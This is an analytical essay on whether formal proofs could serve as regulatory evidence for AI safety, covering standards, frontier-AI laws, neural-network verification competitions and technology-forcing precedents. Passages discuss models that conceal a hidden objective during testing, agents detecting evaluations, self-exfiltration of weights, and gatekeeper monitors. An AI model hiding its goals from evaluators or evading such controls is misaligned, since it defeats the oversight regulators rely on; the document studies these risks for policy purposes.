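CEN-CENELEC adopted one of the missing standards, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. It covers how a company organises its work. When the approval vote closed in June, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still listed it as not harmonised, meaning that following it did not yet create a presumption of compliance. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standards on risk management and trustworthiness as still in development. These are the most likely to settle what evidence satisfies Articles 9 and 15, and whether a proof could count.

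All this delay concerned standards for testing, documentation and management, which are things companies have done for decades. A committee standardising formal models of a home or a job market would have far less existing practice to write down.

### Standards that make room for proof

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A typical property is stability. If a network labels a picture x as a person, the developer tries to prove that

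for every picture x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than r, the label is still "person"

Even a tiny greyscale picture of 1,000 pixels has 5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁹⁹, versions if each pixel can shift by up to two brightness levels either way. A proof covers all of them, but they all show the same person in the same pose, so it doesn't cover a different person or the same person crouching. The only world model the proof needs is a limit on how much a picture can change.

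ISO/IEC 24029-2 is voluntary unless a contract or another rule refers to it. It could still help an assessor decide what to check when they receive a formal proof.

Aviation comes closest to accepting proof as evidence about AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in stages, and in November 2025 it proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI in aviation. Like aviation's existing software standards, the guidance lists objectives that applicants can meet in different ways. EASA has treated formal methods as one possible way to show that a trained network is stable, and has studied their use with Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins. The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account in its aviation rules without interfering with existing certification, so EASA keeps considerable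 freedom to decide what evidence to accept.

EASA's guidance also asks applicants to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system must work. For a camera that helps a pilot find the runway, these might include ranges of altitude, approach angle, daylight and visibility. The applicant must show that the training and test data represent those conditions. A list of ranges is much less than a formal world model, because it does not describe how one thing affects another, but a proof would need most of the same ranges. EASA may therefore be prompting applicants to produce some of the information needed for world models, though it does not require proofs.

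Two industry committees, from the engineering association SAE and the European aviation body EUROCAE, drew up a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. Like DO-178C, it is a process standard, so it covers how engineers specify, train and verify a model. It applies to models that stop learning before they enter service. Evidence of any kind is easier to supply for these models, since a proof about one set of weights may no longer hold after further training.

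The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a functional safety standard, recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, which is close to a prohibition. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is more flexible. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review systems in the first class under existing safety standards. For the second, existing standards are not enough, but other methods can cover what they miss. For the third, no adequate set of methods is known. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it cannot impose requirements, and the TS 22440 series is meant to turn it into something an assessor can apply. A developer whose system falls into the second class would have a reason to offer a proof, because meeting existing standards would not be enough.

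### What frontier developers have to publish

Laws on the most capable AI systems mostly require developers to disclose how they manage risk. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires them to evaluate models that pose systemic risks, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce those risks.

The main duties in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, apply to developers with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, such as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of those risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must normally report a critical incident to the state within 15 days.

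Under SB 53, a developer chooses the methods in its own framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation for not following them. A developer that promised to prove its model could never copy its own weights to an outside machine would have to keep that promise, while a competitor that promised only to run tests would have an easier duty to meet. The law therefore gives companies much the same reason to hold back a proof as the objector at NATS had.

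New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks, but gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state authorise private bodies to certify developers. Certification would have given a developer some protection in lawsuits. Under such a scheme, a certifier could grant that protection in return for proof. But it could also accept tests, and certifiers that compete for customers may not want to be the strictest.

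The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is voluntary and unenforceable, and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. OpenAI has gone further, saying that developers should have to present a safety case before frontier training runs continue. Most laws apply when a product reaches the market, but a model could cause harm inside the company before that. A safety case could include a formal proof about, say, the software that isolates a model during training, but it could also rest entirely on tests and expert judgement. The requirement would therefore create demand for proof only if reviewers rejected weaker evidence.

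### What tests cannot show

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that these laws depend on claims that the evidence they accept cannot support. Suppose a regulator wants to know that a model has no hidden objective, a goal it pursues while appearing to pursue another. A model that conceals such a goal during testing produces the same results as a model without one.

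A good test result may then be only weak evidence, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose an assessor sees a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and a model without one always passes the tests. If a model with a hidden objective would pass nine times in ten, a pass lowers the assessor's estimate only to 4.5%. If it would pass one time in ten, the estimate falls to 0.5%. Tests are therefore useful against models that hide their objectives badly, but they cannot establish how well a model hides its objectives, which the assessor needs to know to interpret a pass.

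Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments. For each, they compared the model access somebody would need to check the safety claims behind it with the access independent evaluators normally get. They call the difference the audit gap. They found none of the instruments fully checkable. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, did best because it largely covers properties that tests can establish, such as robustness to specified inputs. The comparison involves a lot of judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. They also wrongly state that SB 53 has no civil penalties.

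The title of Seth and Sankarapu's paper probably claims too much about the law. SB 53 requires a developer to assess and describe the risk that a model escapes its control, but not to show that the risk is absent. They infer the stronger requirement from what would make the developer's report meaningful, and they accept that a company can comply fully while the gap remains. It would be more accurate to complain that the law lets readers draw conclusions the evidence doesn't support.

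They do not propose formal proof as the remedy, or any new mandate. They want developers to volunteer evidence from inside the model, which independent evaluators would reproduce in a secure computing environment:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to detect a concept, such as a dangerous request, from the model's internal activity.
- Activation patching replaces part of that activity with activity from another input, to find out which components cause a behaviour.
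- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows whether the relevant structure appeared during that training.

The plan includes minimum scores. For instance, given one example with the concept and one without, the probe would have to rank them correctly at least 95% of the time. The evaluator would publish the outcome even if the evidence could not be reproduced. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and some patching are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but describe the full set of methods as aspirational for the largest models.

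Evidence of this kind could add to tests by catching a model that behaves well only under observation. However, the plan covers only claims that an evaluator can check on a set of examples, such as "the model reliably refuses to help with bioweapons", which excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A probe also has to learn from known examples of what it should detect, so it may miss a kind of deception that nobody has seen. A proof would first need a specification of "no hidden objective" that a proof checker could use, and nobody has written one.

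### A failure rate instead of a proof

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) reviewed AI rules in the EU, China and the United States and found none that set a measurable limit on acceptable risk. They propose that, for each use of AI, an authority publicly set δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of input variation the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer would then show that the system's failure rate within ε is no higher than δ. Wasil and colleagues also wanted regulators to set numerical limits, but Levy and Perl explain how a developer would calculate the failure rate.

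Their example is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The developer takes a picture in which the network correctly sees a pedestrian and makes many randomly altered copies within ε. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and if they do not, it applies a mathematical transformation and checks again. If the scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a wrong answer counts as a failure above a confidence of t, the estimated failure rate around that picture is

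p = 1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the wrong answers average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and t is 0.50. The limit is six standard deviations above the mean, so p is about 10⁻⁹.

A developer could get that figure from 1,000 altered pictures, although the highest score among them would typically be only about 0.36. The estimate therefore assumes that the bell curve keeps the same shape from there up to 0.50. If one altered picture in a million made the network miss the pedestrian, the true failure rate would be a thousand times the estimate, but a sample of 1,000 would still have a 99.9% chance of containing no such picture.

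The developer repeats the calculation for n pictures and averages the results. The average could be too low by chance, so the developer adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to fall from the true average. For a chance α of being wrong, the upper bound is

average p + √(ln(1/α)/2n)

The system passes if this bound is at most δ. With 10,000 pictures and α = 1%, the margin alone is 1.5%, so no system could pass if δ were below 1.5%. The next table shows how many pictures a developer would need for stricter limits, assuming the average p is practically zero. The last column gives the number of independent tests that would establish the same limit if none failed.

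| Limit δ | Pictures needed with Hoeffding's margin | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23,000 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 2.3 million | 4,600 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 trillion | 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 billion |

Levy and Perl choose 10⁻⁹ per hour for the braking system, a figure borrowed from aviation. They say that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't calculate it themselves, and they report no measured results for the example. A sample of 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures would take about 73 years at a billion pictures a second. They acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative. A tighter inequality would require fewer pictures, but it would still face the limits of testing that already apply at SIL 4.

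The units also don't match, because the method produces a failure rate per altered picture and the target is a rate per hour. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 in an hour, so if every missed picture counted as a failure, the limit per picture would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴. The limit could be looser because a car can miss one picture and brake on the next, but somebody would have to work out how many misses in a row lead to a collision.

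Earlier experiments give the method some support at much higher failure rates. On networks of about 300 neurons from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, its estimates came within 1% of exact results and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. In a test on a language model with misspelled input, it estimated that 94.44% of variants were harmless when the true figure was 94.61%, even though the scores did not follow a normal distribution. An error of that size is unimportant for a network that fails one time in twenty, but the result provides almost no evidence about whether the method can confirm a rate of one in a billion.

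A proof of robustness covers every picture within ε, including any that an attacker designs. Levy and Perl's bound applies to pictures drawn at random, and they say it does not measure resistance to attack. Since Article 15 of the AI Act mentions inputs designed to make a model fail, their certificate could meet only part of that article. Their method also leaves a chance, α, that the sample was misleading, which a proof does not. However, it works on networks of any size without access to the model's weights, so an outside laboratory could repeat it after every update. Neither method covers conditions outside ε.

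Levy and Perl's bound is itself a behavioural test, so Seth and Sankarapu's objection applies to it when a system can detect that it is being tested, as a capable AI agent sometimes can. Random sampling is a fair way to study a braking camera because the camera cannot detect a test.

The proposal would require the authority to do some modelling. Levy and Perl divide the total allowed risk among different conditions, each weighted by how often cars meet it. If low sun dazzles the camera for 2% of driving time, a failure rate of one in a million in those conditions adds 2 × 10⁻⁸ to the total. The authority would need to check whether 2% is right for Madrid in August and for Helsinki in December, since a carmaker would prefer a lower figure.

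## What could developers prove today if a regulator asked?

A regulator that wanted proof rather than a statistical certificate could get it today for a small program whose job engineers can state exactly. The usual benchmark is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose proof was completed in 2009 by Gerwin Klein and colleagues at the Australian laboratory NICTA. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took roughly two person-years, while the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 were spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse, and the team estimated that proving a second, similar kernel would take only six.

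### Software, and how much AI helps

Testing had exposed 16 defects in seL4's C code, and the proof work exposed another 144. The proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, 600 lines of assembly language and the hardware all worked.

Engineers can use fully automatic tools for narrower questions, such as whether a program can ever write outside its own memory. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the fifteenth competition between such tools, which included a demonstration category of concurrent C programs sponsored by Huawei.

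Most measurements of AI proof-writing count solved exercises. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) noted that success rates on miniF2F, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Later in 2025, Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues gave ordinary language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that they met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, and on 27% in Lean, where the proof writer has to supply far more of the steps. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

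These are large gains, but on small programs, so they don't show how much work verifying seL4 would take now. A kernel's proof consists of thousands of results that depend on one another, and the code, specification and proof all change as the work goes on. A regulator could reasonably expect it to take well under 20 person-years, but could only guess how far under.

Advocates claim more than the measurements show. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a fully automated process that works out which algorithm a trained network has learned, rewrites it in Python and proves it correct in Dafny. The network had learned to add numbers, and the speaker calls it a toy example.

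### Bounding a small neural network

A neural network is also software, but its code explains nothing about what it has learned, so a verifier treats it differently. It takes a region of possible inputs and calculates limits on the outputs. Suppose a tiny network has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and computes

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Each term is a ReLU, a common type of neuron that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The crudest method bounds each neuron separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so this method only proves y ≤ 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never positive together. The crude bound is too loose to prove y ≤ 1.5, but a verifier could split the region at zero. One neuron is off in each half, which gives y ≤ 1. The verifier could also bound each neuron from above with a straight line, (1 + x)/2 for one and (1 − x)/2 for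 the other. The lines add up to 1, which again gives y ≤ 1.

The best tools combine such lines with splitting. They need good lines because 300 neurons can be on or off in up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to check.

Since 2017, researchers have tested verifiers on the neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. 45 experimental networks, each with 300 neurons, share the system's job. Each network takes five numbers describing two aircraft and scores five possible instructions, from a strong left turn to "clear of conflict". One property that researchers try to prove is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 questions in total.

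The original attempts took from seconds to days per question, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) allowed 116 seconds per question. Customers can also buy the method, since MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to check these properties with an add-on to its commercial software.

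### What the 2026 competition measured

The 2026 competition's main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The networks varied greatly in size. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

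| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | What the tool tries to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for sentences | 4,000 | 30 | Reworded versions of a sentence get the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is sensible in a given type of encounter |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Small changes to a picture don't change its label |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | The same, for changes to between one pixel and all of them |

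The 94% is a poor guide to how a new product would do. Almost a third of the questions concerned the small sentence filter, and contestants choose problems that their tools might solve. A simple tool written as a baseline settled 46%.

One set of problems gives a better idea of what a manufacturer would face. It uses image classifiers trained specifically so that verifiers could prove them robust. On a standard set of tiny pictures, one network labelled 84% correctly. For 66% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label would stay correct if every pixel shifted by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels. A similar network trained for shifts of up to 8 levels labelled only 57% correctly, and the proofs covered 35%. Training for provability can evidently greatly reduce ordinary accuracy, and a carmaker could hardly offer a pedestrian detector with such low accuracy.

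The runner-up, Vibecheck, gives some indication of how much work it takes to build a verifier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and it settled only 56 fewer questions than the winner. The result was measured in an independent test, but it is evidence about AI writing verifiers, not proofs.

### Catching a network's mistakes in advance

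A collision-avoidance network can also be wrong on some inputs and still be part of a system that is always right. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) starts with the memory problem that first led engineers to use networks for ACAS Xu. The system looks up its decisions in a table that takes more than 2 GB even after being shrunk by a factor of about 180, while a modern flight computer has 512 MB. A network can approximate the table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

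Christensen and colleagues ran the network on every entry in the original table and stored the ones it got wrong in a small second table, the safety net. In flight, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. Their best networks, with three to five layers of 50 to 100 neurons, matched at least 97% of the data. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. Its answers agree with the original table at every point on the grid.

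A computer can try every entry, so no theorem prover is involved. The guarantee therefore covers only the grid points, but real aircraft fly between them. An earlier study proved agreement over whole regions, but only for aircraft flying at two fixed speeds and already at their closest approach. Christensen and colleagues compressed two tables, both from simplified versions of the system, and the full tables are up to 10,000 times larger.

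An assessor would also have to ask where the table came from. Its designers computed it from a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next situation after each manoeuvre. The table is only as good as this world model's assumptions about how other pilots fly. Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the specification, so the safety net would reproduce any bad advice in it.

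### Controllers that stay behind a barrier

Proving that a machine keeps out of trouble over time requires a description of how it moves. The usual tool is a barrier certificate, a function B of the machine's situation with three properties. It is negative wherever the machine may start, it is positive in every unsafe situation, and the controller never lets it rise from negative to zero. It expresses an invariant as a single number. For the warehouse robot, the invariant that Mitsch and colleagues proved becomes B < 0 whenever the robot is moving, where

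B = v²/2b + V·v/b − distance

B is the gap the robot needs for braking minus the gap it has. If the robot brakes fully while a person keeps approaching at the top speed V, both gaps shrink at the same rate, so B doesn't change.

For machines with more complicated motion, developers train a neural network to serve as B and use a verifier to check it over the whole range of situations. The 2026 competition included 12 such networks, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, for machines whose situation can be described with two to six numbers. By comparison, a robot among ten people would need 40 numbers just for the people, two for each person's position and two for their velocity. Mitsch and colleagues avoided this by assuming the same worst case about everyone.

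Another set of problems in the competition concerned a drone that flies in a vertical plane and whose state is described by six numbers. The problems use a small neural network to approximate the drone's equations of motion, so that the tools don't have to handle trigonometry. Any proof therefore applies only to the approximation. Before an inspector could rely on it, somebody would have to bound the difference between the approximation and the equations, and then between the equations and a drone in a gusty wind.

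### Why nobody offers a proof about a frontier model

In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The planning committee included Tegmark, Russell and Bengio, who all helped to write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the science of building trustworthy AI does not yet fully cover all the risks. It defines verification broadly enough to include qualitative justifications, so evidence far weaker than proof could count.

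The 2026 competition results don't change that conclusion. Language models use the transformer design, and the transformers in the competition's vision problems had at most 76,000 parameters. Some open language models have about a trillion, roughly 13 million times as many.

Faster tools would not be enough, because a verifier also needs a defined region of inputs to check. "Every picture within two brightness levels of this one" is such a region, but nobody has an equivalent for "every request for help with a weapon". The sentence filter in the competition is an attempt at one. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, and part of the benchmark deals with users who ask whether they're talking to a human. It uses many wordings of each question. A language model turned each wording into 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point, and the region is the smallest box around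 those points. A verifier tries to prove that a small network recognises everything in the box as the same question. The proof doesn't cover wordings that fall outside the box or the chatbot's reply.

Critics and advocates largely agree that proving things directly about a large model's weights is impractical. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that model weights are completely intractable to reason about. Among the advocates, Ammann largely accepts that, and Omohundro thinks the methods for small networks are unlikely to be practical for transformers. Ammann and Omohundro would instead prove things about a gatekeeper that stands between the model and the world.

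Ammann describes an arrangement in which a capable AI controls a machine and a simple backup controller waits to take over. Before each step, a gatekeeper checks whether the backup could still bring the machine to safety afterward, and switches to the backup if it couldn't. In the warehouse, an AI of any size could steer the robot as long as B stayed negative, and the proof would concern only the brakes. A regulator could ask for this today, but it requires a model of the warehouse and a safe fallback, so it suits robots much better than AI that gives advice.

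### Is the model right?

The most thorough criticism of the programme concerns that model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that mathematicians prove things about symbols and that nobody has the symbols for biology or society. He illustrates what proof can achieve with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the design of the landing computer had no internal errors, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

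Ammann replies that a model can be vague and still be right. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees is right as long as the temperature never reaches 50, even if nobody can predict its exact value. Engineers call this a sound overapproximation, because the model allows everything that can really happen and some things that can't. The speed V is an example. With such a model, developers don't need the precise physics or the complete data about initial conditions that Dickson demands, but they still have to establish the 50-degree limit by measurement.

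Dickson also assumes that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe rightly objects that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows guarantees that only limit the probability of harm, although Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier paper did speak of systems that provably never lie or escape. Any probability used in a proof still needs evidence. A developer might prove that the robot injures someone less than once in a million hours provided that people run no more than once a day, and an inspector would then ask how the developer measured how often people run.

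Ammann adds a second defence, a runtime monitor like the one Mitsch and colleagues derived for their robot. In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds calls such monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems wrong, because every guarantee here depends on a condition, which the monitor checks. His objection does apply to anyone who advertises the guarantee without stating the condition. A monitor also helps only if it warns early enough, which it did not do for the runner in the aisle.

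How hard it would be to prove that DNA is safe depends on the specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes proofs that the risk from a synthesised sequence stays below a limit. Dickson answers that predicting harm would mean simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading effort simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann thinks it would be enough to check whether any protein that the DNA encodes could help a virus through the membrane of a human cell, which involves a patch about 100 nanometres in radius. She concedes that this check would also block some useful gene therapies. The check would still need a reliable model of how those proteins interact, which Hatfield-Dodds considers wildly beyond the state of the art, and it would cover only infection, which is just one way for DNA to do harm.

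Omohundro's answer is more modest. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. Engineers could probably build that, and it doesn't require modelling the body. But he and Tegmark had written that design systems should refuse anything not provably safe for humans, so he is giving up the part of the claim that Dickson attacked. A regulator could also require this proof without creating demand for a model of human biology.

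Software developers could also settle for proving a weaker claim. One commenter on Dickson's post accepts that a programmer can prove a program free of certain flaws, but asks how anyone would prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. Each message might be harmless by itself. The specification would have to describe every weakness of every machine on the internet, including those nobody has found. Russell's proposed ban on breaking into other computers has the same problem. A developer could instead prove the much narrower claim that the program contacts only machines on an approved list.

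Omohundro is more hopeful about physics. In reply to Dickson, he points out that the known laws cover everything in ordinary experience, that engineers already have formal models of fluids, structures and circuits, and that chemists have begun to write theirs in Lean. Another commenter objects that engineers use local approximations and a lot of experimental data to get from the basic laws to a useful model. He argues that nobody could use quantum theory alone to work out in detail how water freezes under pressure. The objection matters less for a regulator than it sounds. It rules out most models at level 4 of the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, where developers prove the model from physics. But level 3 requires only that experts have audited the model, so developers would not have to derive it from quantum theory, just as railway engineers have never done for a train's brakes.

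Neither side has much to offer on how to model people. Ammann writes that the approach suits subjects that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She thinks it suits chatbots poorly, along with anything that depends on the actions of individuals whose differences don't average out. When a reader asked how to build a sound model of human psychology, another suggested assuming that nobody can be manipulated by fewer than N bits of information and keeping the AI's output below that limit. This has the same form as assuming a limit on how fast people walk. Inspectors can check a walking speed by timing people in an aisle, but nobody knows a safe value of N.

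Dickson was also partly right to expect AI to help with proofs long before it helped with models. Omohundro replied in 2024 that experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a doctorate by 2026, and that safety applications would follow. The Dafny results support the prediction about proofs. Ammann expects AI assistants to help people write models too, by suggesting missing parts and deriving surprising consequences, but she wants experts to stay in charge so that an AI's errors don't enter the model unnoticed. Experts' time would then limit how fast the models can grow.

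### Who would check?

Dickson's last objection is that someone who receives a proof about a machine still has to check that the proof describes the machine in front of them, with no faulty part or secret back door. The user of a chatbot on a distant server can't check this. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant chips, which could tie a proof to a particular program. They can't detect physical faults such as worn brakes, so a regulator would still have to send people to inspect the machine.

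A neural network verifier normally reports only that a property holds, and the assessor has to trust it. That isn't a proof in the sense that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* intends. At the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The winner gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The organisers recorded no errors by Vibecheck, but they generally discover a false proof only when another tool finds a real counterexample. They hope eventually to require a proof that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues also describe borderline cases in which the answer depends on how a particular computer rounds numbers. Until the tools produce checkable proofs, a cautious assessor should run at least two independent verifiers.

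Nobody seems to have counted the people who could do this work. The most specialised group is small. As a rough guide, the competition's teams list 34 people in total, nearly all at universities or public research institutes. Many others could run the tools, and reading a proof's assumptions takes less training than writing the proof. The Canadian reviewer at Darlington learned the notation in a month or two, but he already understood reactors, and reviewing a world model depends mostly on that kind of subject knowledge. For the warehouse, a regulator would need someone who can read a specification, someone who knows how people behave around machinery, and an inspector to visit the site.

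If proofs become easier to produce, the shortage of trained assessors could easily get worse. Suppose fifty robot makers each submit four releases a year, and reviewing the specification and assumptions for each release takes two weeks. That is 400 weeks of work a year, enough for about nine full-time assessors, for one type of machine. If all fifty used a common model that took 20 weeks a year to keep under review, and each release then needed only half a week, the total would fall to 120 weeks, which three assessors could handle. These figures are invented, but the fewer trained staff a regulator has, the more it would gain from a shared model.

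## What happens when a law demands evidence that nobody can yet supply?

Nobody can yet prove much about a household robot or a frontier model, but a legislature could demand proof anyway, hoping that someone would find a way to supply it. The US Congress has passed such "technology-forcing" rules for cleaner cars, fuel made from plant waste and trains that brake automatically. These are only a rough guide to how a proof mandate would work, because they required products rather than evidence.

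| Law | What it demanded | What already existed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act amendments, 1970 | 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel from 1975 cars | experimental devices | devices on most new cars in 1975, full limits delayed to 1980 and 1981 |
| Energy Independence and Security Act, 2007 | 100 million gallons of cellulosic fuel in 2010, rising to 500 million in 2012 | no commercial production | no fuel in 2010 or 2011 |
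| Rail Safety Improvement Act, 2008 | automatic train protection by the end of 2015 | similar systems on some lines | finished in December 2020 |

### Cleaner cars

In the 1950s, Los Angeles County supervisor Kenneth Hahn wanted to require pollution controls on every car sold in the county. According to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), the county's lawyer advised that the rule would not be valid until someone had perfected a device and put it on the market. Carmakers therefore had little reason to perfect one. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay such devices.

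Congress took the opposite approach in December 1970, when it required cars from the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. Carmakers could choose how to meet the requirement. Edmund Muskie, the main sponsor in the Senate, accepted that this meant asking industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". The law let carmakers apply for a single one-year suspension if they had tried in good faith and the technology was not available.

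In 1972, five companies applied for a one-year delay, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned them all down. Judge Leventhal, writing for the appeals court in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), noted that the agency had data from 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles for which the law required cars to stay clean. The court sent the decision back to the EPA. It thought that a year's delay would add little pollution, while a mistaken refusal could do great economic harm.

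The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) records that the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, granted the suspension but set interim limits. He made them stricter in California, which accounted for about 10% of new American car sales.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
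| National limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim limit for 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 |
| Interim limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Ruckelshaus expected California's limits to require catalytic converters, which use metals such as platinum to turn the pollutants in exhaust into less harmful gases. He thought most models sold elsewhere could do without them. He feared that shortages and faulty parts could halt production if every car needed a converter at once. A limited start would give each manufacturer a year's practice.

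The industry moved much faster than he required. More than 80% of new cars had catalytic converters in 1975, compared with none in 1974. Earlier controls had worked by adjusting the engine, which hurt fuel economy and made cars unpleasant to drive. A converter cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine, so carmakers probably had their own reasons to prefer it.

The law worked, although its original deadline did not hold. Congress later delayed the full hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and relaxed a planned limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*). The same study examined patents from 1970 to 1998 and found that the rules led carmakers to invent more, and that American firms became more inventive relative to foreign rivals.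 Today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*.

### Fuel that nobody made

Cellulosic fuel is made from tough plant material, such as switchgrass and farm waste. When Congress set quotas for it in 2007, no company was making it on a commercial scale. Refiners and importers faced fines if they didn't buy the fuel. But whenever the EPA projected that producers would make less than the quota, the law required the agency to lower the quota to its projection.

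The EPA projected that producers would make 5 million gallons of cellulosic biofuel in 2010 and 6.6 million in 2011, but they made none in either year. For 2012, the agency cut the quota from 500 million gallons to about 10 million and said it had set the figure partly to help the industry grow. The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, sued.

In January 2013 the court rejected the 2012 projection because the law called for a neutral prediction. In *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Williams (2013) also explained why the pressure on refiners was unlikely to work. Carmakers that faced penalties over emissions had the engineers who could solve the problem, but refiners could do little about cellulosic fuel except buy it, and they would be fined if its producers failed.

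This case suggests that demand alone may not produce formal world models. The quota guaranteed buyers for whatever fuel the producers could make, but for two years they made none. A proof mandate could likewise give every developer a reason to want a model of how people behave at home and still fail to produce one, because nobody knows how to write it. AI developers are somewhat better placed than the refiners, since they can hire modellers and write software themselves. But much of the data they would need belongs to others, such as warehouse operators and hospitals.

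### Trains that stop themselves

Positive train control brakes a train automatically if it is about to hit another train or take a curve too fast. US accident investigators first made a recommendation about it half a century before railroads finished installing it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chair DeFazio Statement on Railroads Meeting Deadline for Full PTC Implementation* (2020). The investigators believed it could have prevented many fatal crashes (Claims Journal, 2020), but they could only recommend it. Congress made it compulsory in 2008.

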